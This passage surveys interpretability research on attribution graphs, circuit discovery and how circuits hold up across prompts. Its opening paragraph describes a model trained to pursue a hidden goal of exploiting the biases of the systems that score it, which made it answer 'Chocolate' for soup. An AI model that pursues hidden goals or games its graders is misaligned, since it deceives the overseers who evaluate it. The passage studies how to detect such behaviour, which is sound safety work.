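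Another general finding came from a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, satisfying the known biases of the systems that score its answers. Lindsey and colleagues report that features representing those biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. But how often a feature is active doesn't show how much it matters. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", in line with one of the biases. The bias features contributed only weakly to that answer, less than other paths did, but suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

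Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about concluding that a model has no problems. They write that finding none with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed something.

### Reading connections from the weights

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to describe connections between features without using any particular prompt. Each feature has a list of numbers that determines what it reads from the model's internal state, called its encoder, and others that determine what it writes, called its decoders. The virtual weight between an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ measures how well what $s$ writes matches what $t$ reads:

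$$V_{st} = \Bigl\langle \sum_{\ell} W^{s,\ell}_{\text{dec}},\; W^{t}_{\text{enc}} \Bigr\rangle,$$

where the sum covers the layers between the two features.

These virtual weights are the same for every prompt, but many of them are misleading because of interference: millions of features share the same internal state, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games.

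To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together over many texts:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

If two features have a virtual weight of 5 but are never active together, their score is 0. Scoring connections this way made those of the game feature much easier to interpret. However, a pair with a virtual weight of only 0.1 gets a score of 2 if the fraction is 20, so features that are often active together can rank highly despite having almost no direct connection. The formula also gives a score of 0 when one feature always switches another off, because the two are never active together, even though the connection is important.

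Correcting the weights makes them depend on the texts used to calculate the averages, so they describe the model together with a population of inputs, as the aggregate SHAP value does. The corrected weights also leave out connections that pass through attention layers.

Restricting the set of prompts worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between features then made sense. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 promoted answers ending in 5. These results support a general account of how the model adds small numbers, because the prompts covered every such sum in that format.

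### Finding a circuit by averaging over prompts

Many researchers study a task instead of a single prompt. They look for a circuit, a small set of the model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on that task. To score a connection, they use pairs of prompts that call for different answers, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", which need a singular and a plural verb. They run the model on the first prompt but give one connection the value it had on the second, then record how much the output changes.

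Doing this for every connection is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change by multiplying the difference between the connection's two values by the gradient of the output. EAP-IG, a more accurate version, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, much as Integrated Gradients does. The researcher then averages each connection's scores over all the prompts and keeps the connections with the largest absolute averages. As with signed SHAP values, a connection that raises the output on half of the prompts and lowers it on the other half can average to zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that standard methods also ignore differences between positions in a prompt.

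Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much these circuits change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were making verbs agree with their subjects, naming the person who receives something in a story, and completing a range of years with a later year. They repeated EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, on new prompts from the same generator, and on paraphrased prompts. They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The third column converts this into the share that two circuits of equal size would have in common:

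| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Shared connections, if sizes are equal | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 72% | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 88% | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% | 15% |

The last row leaves out verb agreement because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. It is unclear why resampling had the largest effect, since in theory two new sets of prompts should differ about as much as two resamples of the same size.

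Much of the instability comes from the individual scores, which vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was typically about half its average, and for EAP's estimates it was often larger than the average. Averaging EAP's estimates over 100 prompts would reduce the error to about a tenth of the average. That is enough to identify a strong connection, but connections close to the cut-off could still enter or leave the circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core may exist within the changing circuits.

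The choice of settings could matter even more. For one Llama model on the years task, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

### Whether a circuit works on other prompt formats

Some of this variation comes from the method and some from the model. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) improved the scoring formula. When they resampled the prompts, circuits were generally at least as stable as before, and often more stable. They also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in different sentence templates. Prompts with the same template usually had similar circuits. But for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two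 groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common.

An average over both groups would describe a mixture, as the aggregate SHAP values did for the switch model. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express the task in an unlimited number of ways. In one of their examples, a change based on a circuit from another prompt should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular ones instead.

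They call the effect of paraphrasing in Méloux and colleagues' study dramatic, although the average Jaccard index there was about 0.8. The two studies compare different things, because Méloux and colleagues averaged each circuit over a whole set of prompts, which hides differences between individual prompts.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that a model can reuse the same components even when the original circuit no longer describes its behaviour. They studied a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for prompts that mention John and Mary going to a shop and then break off after "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". According to the usual account, the circuit finds the names, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one that is left. Nainani and colleagues added sentences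 that mention Mary again, so that this method should fail. They measured how strongly the full model and the isolated circuit preferred "Mary" to "John":

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Researchers isolate the circuit by replacing the signals outside it with averages, which also removes the information that Mary's name is repeated. The circuit therefore detects only John's repetition and always suppresses "John". When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the longer prompts, they found all the original components and 92% or 85% overlap in connections. The components generalised well, but the original circuit did not explain well how the model handled the new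 prompts.

In other cases, the same problem in a different format involves largely different units. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. For each format, they found the 1% of MLP units with the highest scores.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard index with the digits circuit |
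|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of this size would have an index of about 0.005. But even for English, the overlap is only about a quarter of the units. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English and Spanish. When a problem in words hardly used the digits circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Using the circuit made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it, so the circuit is more useful for predicting failures than successes.

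In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found more in common between formats. They studied models that grade text, either on a scale from 1 to 5 or with a label such as "yes" or "no". The two formats shared a core in the middle and later layers, and separate components then turned the judgement into a number or a label. Paraphrasing the instructions changed a circuit about as little as using a different half of the data, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed it more.

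*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also reports that one verb-agreement circuit works across most sentence templates. It recovered 83% of the behaviour on its main template and 81–88% on most altered versions, but did not generalise when an adverb came before the verb. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Wu and colleagues, because a circuit can be enough to produce the right verb on a new template even if a fresh search on that template would select different connections.

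### Combining graphs from several prompts

Anthropic has released tools for drawing attribution graphs of models with public weights, and several studies in 2026 combined graphs from more than one prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) writes the same fact in $m$ different ways and scores each feature on every version. It discards features whose direction of change differs between versions, then combines a feature's scores $\Phi_i(p)$ with a power mean:

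$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p}\Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

It reports the result for $\rho = \tfrac12$, which favours features that recur across versions, and for $\rho = 2$, which favours features with a large score on any one version. Suppose one feature scores 1 on all four versions of a prompt, and another scores 4 on one version and 0 on the rest. The first gets 1 under both settings, while the second gets 0.25 with $\rho = \tfrac12$ and 2 with $\rho = 2$, so the ranking reverses. Reporting both results shows whether a feature is important in general or only for one wording.

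*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) measures how much each feature's activation varies between versions of a question, and separates a stable core from features that depend on its wording. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also reports a stable core across prompts, in graphs that explain how a model represents a concept. Another approach, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, starts with the graph for one prompt and tests its features on related prompts. For example, a feature labelled "Texas" should also respond when the prompt mentions Houston.

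These methods can show that a mechanism doesn't depend on one choice of words, but the conclusion still applies only to prompts like those in the sample. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs of 20 responses to messages about suicide into one graph for each model, and describes the results as showing recurring concepts, not causes. One of its three models had no suitable transcoder, so the researchers analysed its responses with a related model, whose internal workings may differ. They also chose responses that scored highly for inattention to the user, so a concept that recurs in these graphs may be uncommon in the models' other responses.
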